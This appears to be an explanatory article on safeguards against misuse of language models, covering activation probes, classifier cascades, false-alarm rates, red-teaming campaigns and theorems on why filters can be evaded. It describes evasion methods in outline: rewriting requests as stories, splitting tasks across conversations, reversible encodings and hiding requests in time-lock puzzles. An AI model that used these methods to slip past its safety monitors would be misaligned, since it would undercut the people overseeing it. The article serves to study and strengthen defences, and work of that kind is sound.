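A language model consists of layers. For each token, a layer takes a list of numbers, called activations, from the layer below and computes a new list for the layer above. Activations reflect the current token and all the text before it, and the model uses those of the last layer to calculate the probability of each possible next token. A single activation seldom has a clear meaning, but some combinations of activations differ between harmful and harmless text, and a probe can learn these from labelled examples.

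A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. After t tokens, its score and its estimate are

z_t = w · a_t + b

P(harmful | first t tokens) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z_t))

where a_t is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. A score of 0 means a probability of 50%, a score of 3 means 95% and a score of −3 means 5%. Suppose there were only two activations, 0.5 and 2, with weights of 1 and 1.5, and b = −1. The score would be 0.5 + 3 − 1 = 2.5, which gives a probability of 92%. Training changes only w and b, so the protected model writes exactly as it did before.

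Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much computation monitoring adds to a model with 27 billion weights, which they take to have 46 layers with 4,096 activations each. The probe reads 46 × 4,096 = 188,416 activations per token and performs one multiplication and one addition for each, or about 377,000 operations. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about two operations per weight, or 8 billion per token, roughly 21,000 times as many. By the same rule, the protected model needs 54 billion, so the classifier adds about 15% to the computation for each token and the probe adds less than 0.001%.

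Normally, only the organisation that runs a model can use a probe, because companies that sell access to a model do not usually give customers its activations. A probe also works only on the model it was trained on, because other models' activations follow different patterns. The Sing Team had to adapt SingProbe separately to each of 29 open models.

### Averaging scores and weighting the loss

A single token can get a high score by accident, which would cut off a harmless answer if the software stopped a response at the first alarm. During training, Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the scores of the latest 16 tokens. Suppose 15 of them score −3 and one scores 9. On its own, the score of 9 would mean a probability of harm above 99.9%, but the average is −2.25, which means a probability of about 10%. Harmful instructions usually span many tokens, so their average stays high. Much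 shorter or much longer windows worked less well. In live use, the software keeps a running average that favours recent tokens, because this requires storing only one number between tokens.

The other change concerns labels. As with most safety data, each training example has one label for the whole exchange. Two versions of the burglar scene might share an opening about coffee and rain, but one is labelled "harmful" because the old man goes on to list tools and steps, and the other "harmless" because he talks about his regrets. If every token counts equally, the shared opening is treated as harmful in one example and harmless in the other. Its combined loss, −log p − log(1 − p), is lowest at p = 0.5, so the probe would learn to give the opening a 50% chance of being harmful.

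Cunningham and colleagues instead give each token t of a response the weight

exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ exp(z̄_s / τ), summed over all tokens s in the response

where z̄_t is the averaged score and τ, which they set to 1, controls how unequal the weights are. Tokens that the probe already considers harmful get most of the weight.

Suppose each version of the scene has 10 tokens of shared opening and 10 of continuation, and a partly trained probe gives harmless tokens an averaged score of −3 and harmful ones 3. In version B, all 20 tokens have the same weight, so the opening carries half of the total. In version A, each harmful token has e⁶ (about 403) times the weight of an opening token, so the opening carries only 0.25% of the total. With these weights, the loss for the opening is lowest when the probe gives it about a 0.5% probability of being harmful, rather than the 50% that equal weights would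 give. The probe therefore learns to treat the opening as harmless, because nearly all the weight on the opening comes from version B.

The weighting also discourages false alarms. If the probe gave a single token in version B a score of 3, that token would account for about 95% of the response's loss, and training would quickly push its score down. Anthropic's 2025 output classifier had learned to estimate from each prefix how the response would end, whereas the new probe learns to keep its score low until something harmful appears.

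In a test on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, a probe with both changes let the fewest attacks through, and one with neither let the most through. The best version, which used every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, missed about 1.4% of the attacks. It did better than a small text classifier and almost as well as one about three times larger, which Anthropic built from Claude Haiku 4.5. All three were set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but at that setting the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

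These attacks were static, since red-teamers had written them for other systems. Cunningham and colleagues also counted an attack as blocked if the classifier raised an alarm at any point, even near the end of a harmful answer. They acknowledge that this may understate how often attacks succeed.

### SingProbe

Anthropic's weights depend on the probe's own scores, which mean very little when training begins. *SingProbe Technical Report* argues that a token with a high score by chance can then get most of the weight, so the probe learns from noise. SingProbe gives each token a weight proportional to

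exp(β · p_t / T), where β = s / τ, up to a maximum of 1

Here p_t is the estimated probability of harm, s is the standard deviation of these probabilities over the training batch, and T and τ are constants. If the probe gives every token nearly the same probability, s and β are close to zero and all tokens count almost equally. As the probe starts to distinguish between tokens, β rises and those with a higher p_t gain weight. If τ were 0.2, the weighting would reach full strength once s reached 0.2.

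SingProbe also uses probabilities where Anthropic uses raw scores. Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, no token can have more than e^(1/T) times the weight of another in the same response. That limit is about 2.7 if T = 1 and about 22,000 if T = 0.1, so how much the limit matters depends heavily on T.

The new weighting seems to make only a small difference. On eight sets of labelled responses, the average F1 score was 0.854 with equal weights, 0.865 with the team's reproduction of Anthropic's method and 0.873 with SingProbe. The best separate guard model scored 0.860. On SingStreamBench and the other streaming tests, SingProbe and the reproduction were practically tied. Most of the benefit appears to come from weighting suspicious tokens more heavily, and much less from the cautious start.

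The probe reads three layers of the protected model and produces ten scores at each token. Eight classify what the user is asking for, one rates the safety of the response and one estimates the risk that it contains invented facts. Reading more than three layers improved safety detection very little, whereas Anthropic's probe kept improving until it read every layer. However, the Sing Team measured performance across all thresholds, while Cunningham and colleagues counted missed attacks at one strict threshold, where small differences between probes may matter more.

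To measure the delay, the team sent between 1 and 32 requests at a time to Ling-3.0-flash, one of Ant Group's own models, with prompts of 8,192 tokens and responses of 1,024. The time between tokens rose by 0.18% to 0.47%, which adds less than 0.04 seconds to an answer that normally takes 8 seconds. The claimed overhead of less than 0.5% covers only the time between tokens. If the probe also read the prompt, the first token arrived about 1% to 2% later, although the measurements at some loads varied too much to be exact.

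A probe's performance also depends on the quality of the model it reads. In a test on newly generated responses, SingProbe had an average F1 score of 0.645 on Ling-3.0-flash, higher than three separate language models used as judges. On the smaller Ling-3.0-tiny, it scored 0.473, lower than all three. The team had no human labels for these responses and treated the majority verdict of the other three detectors as correct, so the scores measure agreement more than accuracy.

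The Sing Team's pruning experiment, in which software discarded risky continuations, shows how a probe could reduce the computation needed for a search like RAIN's. SingProbe's score is ready as soon as the model finishes a 64-token continuation, so the model does not have to judge each text separately. Discarding continuations at random hardly changed the share of unsafe responses, so the improvement came from the scores and not just from having fewer branches. However, the team first generated 3,072 completions and then calculated what would have remained after pruning. It did not measure how long users would wait for a live version to respond, and the model would still have to generate every branch the software discards.

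### Harm hidden in a very long prompt

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google now uses such probes in public versions of Gemini. The researchers tested the probes only on prompts and found that an ordinary linear probe can fail almost completely when a prompt is very long.

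A common way to judge a whole prompt is to average the probe's scores for all the tokens in it. Suppose a harmful request of 100 tokens, each scoring 10, is hidden in 900,000 tokens of ordinary computer code, each scoring −1. The average is about −0.999, almost the same as for the code alone. Using the highest score instead would find the request, but in a prompt this long the probe is also more likely to score at least one harmless token too high.

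Kramár and colleagues chose a compromise. Their probe passes the activations through a small neural network, takes an average over every window of ten tokens, using learned weights for the tokens, and outputs the highest average. The table compares this probe with two simpler ones and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that classified the prompt from its text. The rewritten attacks are requests that another Gemini model had turned into stories.

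| Check | Long attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | False alarms, long prompts | False alarms, short prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 47.6% | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.7% | 14.2% | 13.6% | 1.0% |
| Google's chosen probe | 3.0% | 42.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 20.7% | 0.7% | 0.3% |

The running average resembles the one Anthropic uses in live operation, but Google's linear probe was not trained with Anthropic's weighting. The Google probe's high false-alarm rate is therefore not evidence that Anthropic's probe has the same problem.

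Google's researchers trained these probes only on short prompts. Training a different kind of probe on long prompts reduced the share of long attacks it missed to 1.3%, but cost 22 times as much because the activations for so many tokens did not fit in the processors' memory. Both approaches remained highly vulnerable to rewritten attacks.

To choose thresholds, Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on an ordinary prompt as ten times as bad as a missed attack. By this measure, the chosen probe had an error of 2.64% and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 2.04%. These results show that a probe can perform nearly as well as a language model at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. The paper states in places that its probes outperform the language models, but these results do not support that.

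### Why a probe and a text classifier work well together

A probe uses the protected model's own processing of a prompt, while a text classifier has to interpret the same words by itself. If a prompt uses a code that the protected model can decode but a small classifier cannot, the protected model's activations may reflect the decoded meaning. However, a linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of activations, so it may confuse a legitimate chemistry question with a dangerous one when the two produce similar activations. A text classifier can weigh the details of the wording.

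Cunningham and colleagues tested whether the probe and text classifiers make different errors by having each rank the same jailbreak attempts by harmfulness. The probe's ranking was less similar to the Haiku 4.5 classifier's than two text classifiers' rankings were to each other. All were trained on the same kind of data, so the difference probably comes from their inputs. Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier let through fewer attacks than using either alone. It also worked better than averaging two text classifiers, and used less compute. The researchers chose the best weights on the same exchanges they used for the test, which can make results look better than they are, but equal weights did almost as well.

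The production system combines the two checks in a cascade:

1. The probe scores every exchange while the protected model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is writing.
2. If the score passes a threshold, the software sends the exchange to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5.
3. The software calculates a final score of 0.55 × the probe's score + 0.45 × the classifier's score, and uses this to decide whether to refuse.

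Suppose, using invented numbers, that the final threshold is 0. A student's chemistry question gets 2 from the probe and −4 from the classifier. The final score is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, so the student gets an answer. A disguised attack gets 4 from the probe and −2 from the classifier, which fails to recognise it. The final score is 2.2 − 0.9 = 1.3, so the software blocks the attack, which would have succeeded against the classifier alone. However, the cascade cannot catch an attack to which the probe gives a low score, because it never passes that exchange to the classifier.

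The researchers ran this system on real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 without acting on its results. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the complete system flagged 0.05%. Fewer than one in a hundred escalated exchanges would therefore have ended in a refusal. This many false alarms are acceptable in a first stage because they use some extra computation but do not affect the user.

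The table compares the four systems that Anthropic built in turn. The earlier pair of input and output filters counts as 100% for computation.

| System | Computation | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output filters | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then text classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The last system needs about a fortieth of the exchange classifier's computation. If the original filters added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the protected model, as in Anthropic's 2025 test, this system would add about 0.8%.

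Part of this saving did not come from probes. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the exchange classifier with two text classifiers, a more efficient large classifier alone cut computation to a third. The probe's effect is clearer in the last step, where it replaced the small text classifier. The small classifier needed a third as much computation as the larger one and read all traffic, while the larger one read about 10%. If reading all traffic with the larger classifier takes 1 unit of computation, this arrangement takes 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The probe adds almost no computation and escalates 5.5% of traffic, so the new total is about 0.055, an eighth as much. This matches the fall from 27.8% to 3.5%.

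The refusal rate should also be read with caution. Cunningham and colleagues compare their final system's 0.05% with the 0.38% from Anthropic's 2025 paper, but two of their intermediate systems refused even less traffic. The final system uses less compute than those two and had the fewest serious weaknesses per red-teaming attempt.

Google's cascade accepts a prompt if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, flags it if the score is above an upper one, and sends it to Gemini 2.5 Flash only if the score is in between. Sending 8% of prompts to Flash produced fewer errors than either check alone, and even a cascade costing about a fiftieth as much as Flash outperformed it. The margins of error are wide and overlap, so the ranking is uncertain. Beyond a certain point, sending more prompts to Flash increased the error, which suggests that the probe was right about some prompts that Flash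 misjudged.

According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's 2025 safeguards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 instead began with a fast classifier that checked whether a conversation was about a sensitive topic such as biology. Only those conversations went to a second check, which used more compute and looked for harm. A topic is probably harder to disguise than a bad intention, but this kind of filter also has to send every harmless biology question to the second check.

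### Ten harmful exchanges in a million

Even a false-positive rate of 0.05% can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 10 of a million exchanges are harmful, and the system catches 95% of them and flags 0.05% of the harmless ones. On average, it catches 9.5 harmful exchanges and flags 999,990 × 0.0005, or about 500, harmless ones, so about 500 of roughly 510 alarms are false. At the same detection and false-positive rates, the share of false alarms falls as harmful exchanges become more common.

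| Harmful exchanges per million | Caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 500 | 98% |
| 100 | 95 | 500 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 500 | 34% |

A better detection rate would hardly help in the first row, because it could raise the number of harmful exchanges caught only from 9.5 to ten. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.001%, roughly a fiftieth of the assumed rate.

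These are assumptions, and nobody knows the true number of harmful exchanges. Anthropic's measured 0.05% covers all flags, including correct ones, so the false-positive rate on that traffic should be no higher than about 0.05%. The 0.05% is also an average, and the rate is probably higher on sensitive subjects.

A real case gives some idea of how rare serious misuse can be. As The Next Web reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the messages users sent while the filters were off for harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, about nine per million if each transcript counts as one chat. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations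 had potentially dangerous as well as legitimate uses. Contractors may behave differently from the public, and staff did not read the chats Claude had not flagged.

### Refusal, a weaker model or later review

When most alarms are false, how a product responds to them matters a great deal to ordinary users. A refusal gives them no help, but the product can instead pass the request to a less capable model, which may still give a harmless user what they need and should be less useful to an attacker. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes how this works for Claude Opus 5 and the newer Opus 5.5, where the outcome depends on the subject.

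| Flagged request | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 may answer | Opus 4.8 may answer |
| Biology with both harmless and dangerous uses | Opus 5 answers | No switch; safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.8 |
| Certain work on building frontier language models | Opus 5 answers | No switch |
| Attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning | Blocked | Blocked |

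The software reruns the blocked request on the weaker model, tells the user about the switch and labels the answer with that model's name. The weaker model has its own safeguards, so it may also refuse. The conversation stays with that model until the user switches back. Switching back can trigger the same alarm because the flagged message is still in the conversation. Anthropic suggests editing that message first. Users can turn off automatic switching, and a flagged request then pauses the conversation instead.

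The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memories. They must do this to detect a request hidden in a document, but it means text the user did not write can cause a false alarm.

Developers who use Claude through Anthropic's API have to set up the switch themselves. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* explains that the API marks a blocked request to Claude Fable 5 as a refusal and names the classifier that blocked it. This lets developers tell a classifier's block from the model itself declining. They can also have the API retry blocked requests with Opus 4.8.

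Anthropic also varies access by user. Security professionals with a legitimate defensive purpose can apply for fewer cyber restrictions on Opus 5, though not on Opus 5.5, and life-sciences organisations have a similar programme. This helps because a vaccine laboratory and an attacker may ask the same question about a virus, and no classifier can tell them apart from the question alone. However, the defence then depends partly on checking applicants, and people who only occasionally have a legitimate question may not find it worthwhile to apply.

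False alarms can also cost users money. To make coordinated attacks on its safeguards more expensive, Anthropic charges for some requests, including those on biology, that its classifiers block before the model writes anything. It says it chose the categories with the lowest false-positive rates, but users still pay when a harmless biology question triggers the classifier.

A less strict response is to let the answer through and examine the conversation later. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that Anthropic has run since June 2026. After each response, the software adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation. Claude states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, whether Claude refused and how urgently a person should review the conversation, and gives a one-sentence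 explanation. The user does not see this exchange. Like a probe, the method reuses the protected model's earlier work. The software has stored the model's calculations for the whole conversation, so the model has to process only the instruction and write a few tokens.

At a false-positive rate of 1% on Claude Fable 5, the check flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful and 94% of those it rated high priority. These figures measure agreement with that classifier, which can itself be wrong. At that false-positive rate, a million harmless conversations would produce 10,000 false flags, far too many for automatic refusals. The flags are more useful for choosing what to review, since the priority scores let reviewers start with the most serious cases. Zhang and colleagues report that the check has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

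According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, the check does not block anything, and Anthropic still relies on its real-time safeguards to do that. A prompt that misled Claude when it answered is still in the conversation that Claude later assesses, and Anthropic acknowledges that the check may miss harm when users deliberately try to evade it.

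## What happens when the attacker adapts

Many researchers test run-time defences on attacks prepared for undefended models, as Li and colleagues did with RAIN. These tests measure how well a defence handles those attacks, but an attacker who knows about the defence has no reason to keep using them.

Suppose a hypothetical filter blocks 998 of 1,000 published jailbreaks, which gives an attack success rate of 0.2%. That rate applies to an attacker who picks one jailbreak at random and gives up if it fails. An attacker who tries all 1,000 will find the two that still work and, if those two work on most questions, can use them to succeed most of the time. An attacker can also design new prompts against the defence itself, as Brown and colleagues did when they raised the success rate against one self-evaluating model from 0% to 57%.

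Attackers also have an advantage because developers must settle on a defence before releasing it, and attackers can then study it for as long as they like. Cryptographers have therefore assumed since the nineteenth century that the attacker knows how a system works. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences individually by this standard. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

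Nasr and colleagues criticise researchers for testing defences with fixed collections of old prompts, or with a general-purpose search program that is given little computing power and not adjusted to the defence. Better programs would probably not be enough. Programs that need little computing power find weaknesses in image classifiers far more effectively than people do, but skilled people still regularly defeat language-model defences that programs have failed to break. A convincing test therefore needs human attackers who know the design and have a good reason to keep trying.

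### Anthropic's red-teaming

The most detailed public evidence of this kind comes from Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues described the classifiers' design to participants in the 2025 programme. For most of the programme, they also told participants which of their responses had passed and let them submit an improved attack. Cunningham and colleagues largely kept this protocol when they compared four later systems: a new version of the 2025 pair of input and output filters, the exchange classifier, a cascade of two text classifiers, and the production system that begins with a probe.

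Participants joined through HackerOne, a company that organises rewards for people who report security flaws. The highest reward was $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign. To earn it, a participant had to find one strategy that made the model answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

As in 2025, a response passed if it scored at least half as much as an unprotected model's response on a rubric, a list of expected details. A language model wrote the rubric for each question, and language models scored the responses. Cunningham and colleagues define a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that gets passing responses to more than five of the eight questions.

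| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0088 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

The campaigns differed in size, so Cunningham and colleagues rank the systems by vulnerabilities per thousand queries. By this measure the production system is the best and the old pair of filters the worst. However, these rates rest on very few discoveries. The intervals in the last column assume that participants find vulnerabilities at random and at a constant rate. In that case, the number they find follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of finding exactly k is

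P(k) = e^(−m) · mᵏ / k!

where m is the rate multiplied by the number of queries in thousands. Each interval covers the rates at which the observed count would not be surprisingly high or low.

All four intervals overlap. If the production system were as weak as the old filters, 198,000 queries would reveal an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities. The chance of finding one or none would be e^(−3.7) × (1 + 3.7), or about 12%, so luck could plausibly explain the production system's low count.

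The evidence is somewhat stronger if we group the three newer systems, which can all judge a response in the context of its prompt. Participants found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries to these systems. If all four systems were equally vulnerable, there would be a chance of between 4% and 5% that the old filters accounted for 13 or more of the 21 discoveries. Judging the whole exchange therefore probably helps, but the ranking of the three newer systems is very uncertain.

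Even these calculations make the results look more precise than they are, because queries are not independent. A participant with a promising idea may send hundreds of variations, and a few skilled people may make most of the discoveries. Each query also takes very little effort. In the campaign against the production system, participants made about 198,000 attempts in an estimated 1,736 hours, or nearly two a minute.

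The conditions also changed between campaigns. For the cascade and the production system, Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions. Sharma and colleagues had found that successful reports ranged from four for the hardest question to over 30 for the easiest, so changing half of the questions could alter the results by itself. Cunningham and colleagues also gave participants sample questions with rubrics, which should have made the attackers more effective. They offered more for universal attacks and less for narrower ones, which may have discouraged participants from reporting partial successes. Queries no longer used up participants' credits, so participants may have sent more queries for each idea, which would lower the rate without any improvement in the defence.

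The time taken to find vulnerabilities does not settle the ranking either. Participants found four attacks on the old filters that got all eight questions answered in at least half the normal detail, and reported spending an average of 27 hours per attack. The only such attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours. High-risk vulnerabilities in the cascade took an average of 33 hours to find, and the only one in the production system took 30. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the quickest discovery in every other system took less time than this. But the quickest of 13 discoveries will usually come sooner than a single discovery, even if both systems are equally hard to attack.

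No attack on the production system got all eight questions answered. But even if such attacks were as frequent as they were against the old filters, where 695,000 queries produced four, a campaign of 198,000 queries would produce none about 32% of the time. The cascade gives another reason for caution about this result. Participants in the reward programme sent it 569,000 queries without finding an attack that got every question answered in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. Expert red-teamers outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks of the same system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

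### What evasion costs the attacker

An attack that gets past a classifier may still produce a poor answer, as Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 4 showed. The test used four-option science questions, so guessing would score about 25%. The milder disguise lowered the model's score from 74.2% to 49%, removing about half of its advantage over guessing. The more damaging one lowered it to 32.3%, removing about 85% of that advantage.

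The loss is greater in a task with many steps. Suppose a process required ten correct answers, each independently as likely as on this test. The chance of getting all ten right would be about 5% under normal conditions, 0.08% with the milder disguise and 0.001% with the more damaging one. The steps of a real task are not independent exam questions, so these figures are only illustrative. An expert could also notice and correct some of the mistakes, but a non-expert often could not.

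Attackers who keep searching may also find disguises that do less damage to the model's answers. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI systems, reports that the forbidden information its universal jailbreaks extract is nearly as accurate as that from a similarly capable model without safeguards. The main burden on the best attackers may therefore be the time they spend searching, with little loss in the quality of the answers.

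### Hidden meanings and the limits of reading text

Mathematical results on filters concern a stronger requirement, that a filter stop every attack. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) prove in *LLM Censorship* that a filter cannot do this by reading only the response and judging its meaning. They assume that the model can follow a user's instruction to transform its response reversibly, and that the filter has no access to the user's choice of transformation. They also treat the transformed text as equally harmful if the user knows how to reverse it.

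Suppose the filter permits text A and forbids text B. Some reversible transformation turns B into A. The filter cannot distinguish an innocent A from a transformed B, so it would have to block A to be safe. The same argument applies to every permitted text, so the filter must permit everything or nothing.

This worst case is not always a practical threat. If the transformation replaces one complete text with another, the user must already have B to define it. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker would usually need a general method that works on unknown text, and that a model may make mistakes when applying it. The strict result also does not cover a filter that reads the prompt and response together, as an exchange classifier does, because the prompt may reveal the transformation.

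A filter that reads prompts cannot always predict what will happen if the model runs a program contained in a prompt. Under Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation, no procedure can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The theorem strictly applies to idealised machines with unlimited memory, but Glukhov and colleagues argue that a general method is hard to build for real computers too, citing the difficulty of detecting viruses and other malicious software.

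They also describe attackers who divide a task into harmless parts and ask for each in a separate conversation. A filter might judge every part correctly and still fail to prevent the harm. The attacker has to know which parts to request and how to combine them, so this method may be of little use to a novice.

### Why a filter weaker than the model can miss an attack

A filter that runs on every prompt usually has to be much cheaper than the model it protects. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, show how an attacker could exploit this difference. Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a kind of encryption that is quick to create but takes a set number of steps to open, even with many processors working at once. In the version they use, the puzzle's solution is

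r^(2ᵗ) mod n

where n is the product of two secret prime numbers p and q, r is a whole number smaller than n, and "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Somebody who does not know the primes has to square r, take the remainder and repeat this t times. The creator knows the primes, so they can replace the exponent 2ᵗ with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

For example, let p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, so that n = 77. Someone who doesn't know the primes would start with 2 and ten times square the number and take the remainder after dividing by 77, ending with 16. The creator divides 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by (p − 1)(q − 1) = 60, gets a remainder of 4 and calculates 2⁴ = 16 directly. With very large primes and a large t, the creator's calculation is still quick, but everyone else's is long. Nobody has proved that there is no other shortcut, so the theorem assumes that such puzzles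 exist.

In the construction by Ball and colleagues, an attacker encrypts a harmful request with the solution to such a puzzle, then encodes the puzzle and the encrypted request in the seemingly random word choices of an ordinary-looking prompt. The model runs long enough to solve the puzzle, decrypt the request and obey it. A filter that runs for far fewer than t steps cannot solve the puzzle or distinguish the prompt from an innocent one, so it must either let the attack through or block innocent prompts as well.

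The theorem requires a large variety of innocent prompts, nearly all of which the filter must accept. It also assumes that the filter, when in use, lacks full access to the model's internal workings, though the filter may query the model during its own training. A filter with as much computing power as the model could open the puzzle, but it would cost about as much to run, and the developer would also have to make sure it was safe.

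Ball and colleagues prove that a model with this weakness can exist, not that current chatbots have it. They acknowledge that their model, designed to search prompts for hidden puzzles, may behave in a contrived way, but they argue that weaknesses in cryptography that once seemed artificial have later led to real attacks, such as a 2016 theft of more than $60 million in the digital currency system Ethereum. A simpler version of the problem already exists, because small guard models cannot read some languages and encodings. The AI Security Institute warns that this can make a more capable model easier to attack than a less capable one.

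This theorem covers only filters that check prompts, so an output filter might still detect the harmful response. Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem in which even a filter that runs for longer than the model cannot distinguish harmful responses from safe ones. Here, an outside judge, which represents the real world, decides what is harmful, and the filter cannot consult it. A user presumably could not uncover the hidden content in a reasonable time either, so the theorem applies better to a plan with unforeseen consequences than to instructions that an attacker wants to read and follow.

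Ball and colleagues conclude that developers cannot make a model safe with external filters alone. Their proofs do not rule out using a probe, because it reads the model's activations after the model has done the heavy computation. In their construction, those activations should reflect the decrypted request once the model has solved the puzzle. But a probe might not classify the request as harmful, and nobody has proved that it always would.

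### How long a defence holds

An attack that must exist in theory may still take a long time to find. Glukhov and colleagues accept that detectors can make an attacker's work harder, and they recommend combining detectors with ordinary security measures such as access controls and user monitoring. Nasr and colleagues set a stricter standard, holding that a defence is not secure in the cryptographic sense if a cluster of processors can break it in 24 hours. Such a defence may still be worth having if the developer wants to delay attackers rather than guarantee that they fail.

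The AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks for every system whose safeguards it has tested. The time its experts needed to find one for biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls this a roughly 40-fold improvement. However, the increase partly reflects the difference between copying an attack and inventing one, because the 10-minute attack used a weakness that was already public and the seven-hour attack was new. If somebody published the new attack, others might be able to repeat it in minutes, until the developer fixed the weakness.

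Protection also varied greatly within a single product. For one model, the institute's experts needed five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse but only 10 minutes for another kind of harmful request. They needed 20 minutes for a model with downloadable weights, because an attacker can easily remove such a model's refusal training and switch off any separate monitor. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), written by the leader of the institute's red team, attributes the improvements to the effort developers put into safeguards.

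Public tests in 2026 had similar outcomes. In February, the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The institute also tested GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April, for its ability to carry out cyberattacks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute's researchers needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had provided. The jailbreak also worked when the model carried out tasks over several turns, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. The six-hour figure therefore applies to an earlier version of the safeguards, and it is not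 directly comparable with the seven hours for biological misuse.

Defenders can adapt too. For its later model GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours, or about 80 years on a single GPU, searching automatically for universal jailbreaks. It also reproduces reported jailbreaks, changes the safeguards and tests them again. The amount of computing time alone does not show how hard the remaining weaknesses are to find.

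The speed of repair can matter as much as the difficulty of the search. Suppose an attacker needs T hours to find a jailbreak, which then works for L hours before the developer fixes it. If the attacker starts a new search immediately after each repair, the share of the time with a working jailbreak is

L / (T + L)

If an attacker takes six hours to find a jailbreak and the developer repairs the weakness 48 hours later, the attacker has a working jailbreak 89% of the time. Cutting the repair time to two hours lowers this share to 25%. But if the attacker's search takes only 10 minutes, the share is 92% even with a two-hour repair. These repair times are invented, and a developer cannot repair a weakness that nobody has noticed.

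Red-teaming may also overstate how easily real attackers succeed. Anthropic's participants sent about 53,000 queries on average for each high-risk vulnerability they found in the old filters, and 198,000 for the one they found in the production system. An ordinary user who sent that many suspicious queries might lose access long before succeeding. But an attacker can use several accounts or keep a discovery secret, and some attackers have far more to gain than a $35,000 reward.

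The AI Security Institute argues that a delay is useful even if somebody eventually breaks every defence. Strong safeguards on the most capable systems create what it calls an "adaptation buffer", a period in which a new capability exists but is not yet cheaply available for misuse. During this period, governments and companies can prepare while people use the capability for beneficial purposes. The buffer is temporary because the cost of building a model with a given capability has historically fallen quickly, which makes it harder over time to ensure that every such model has safeguards.
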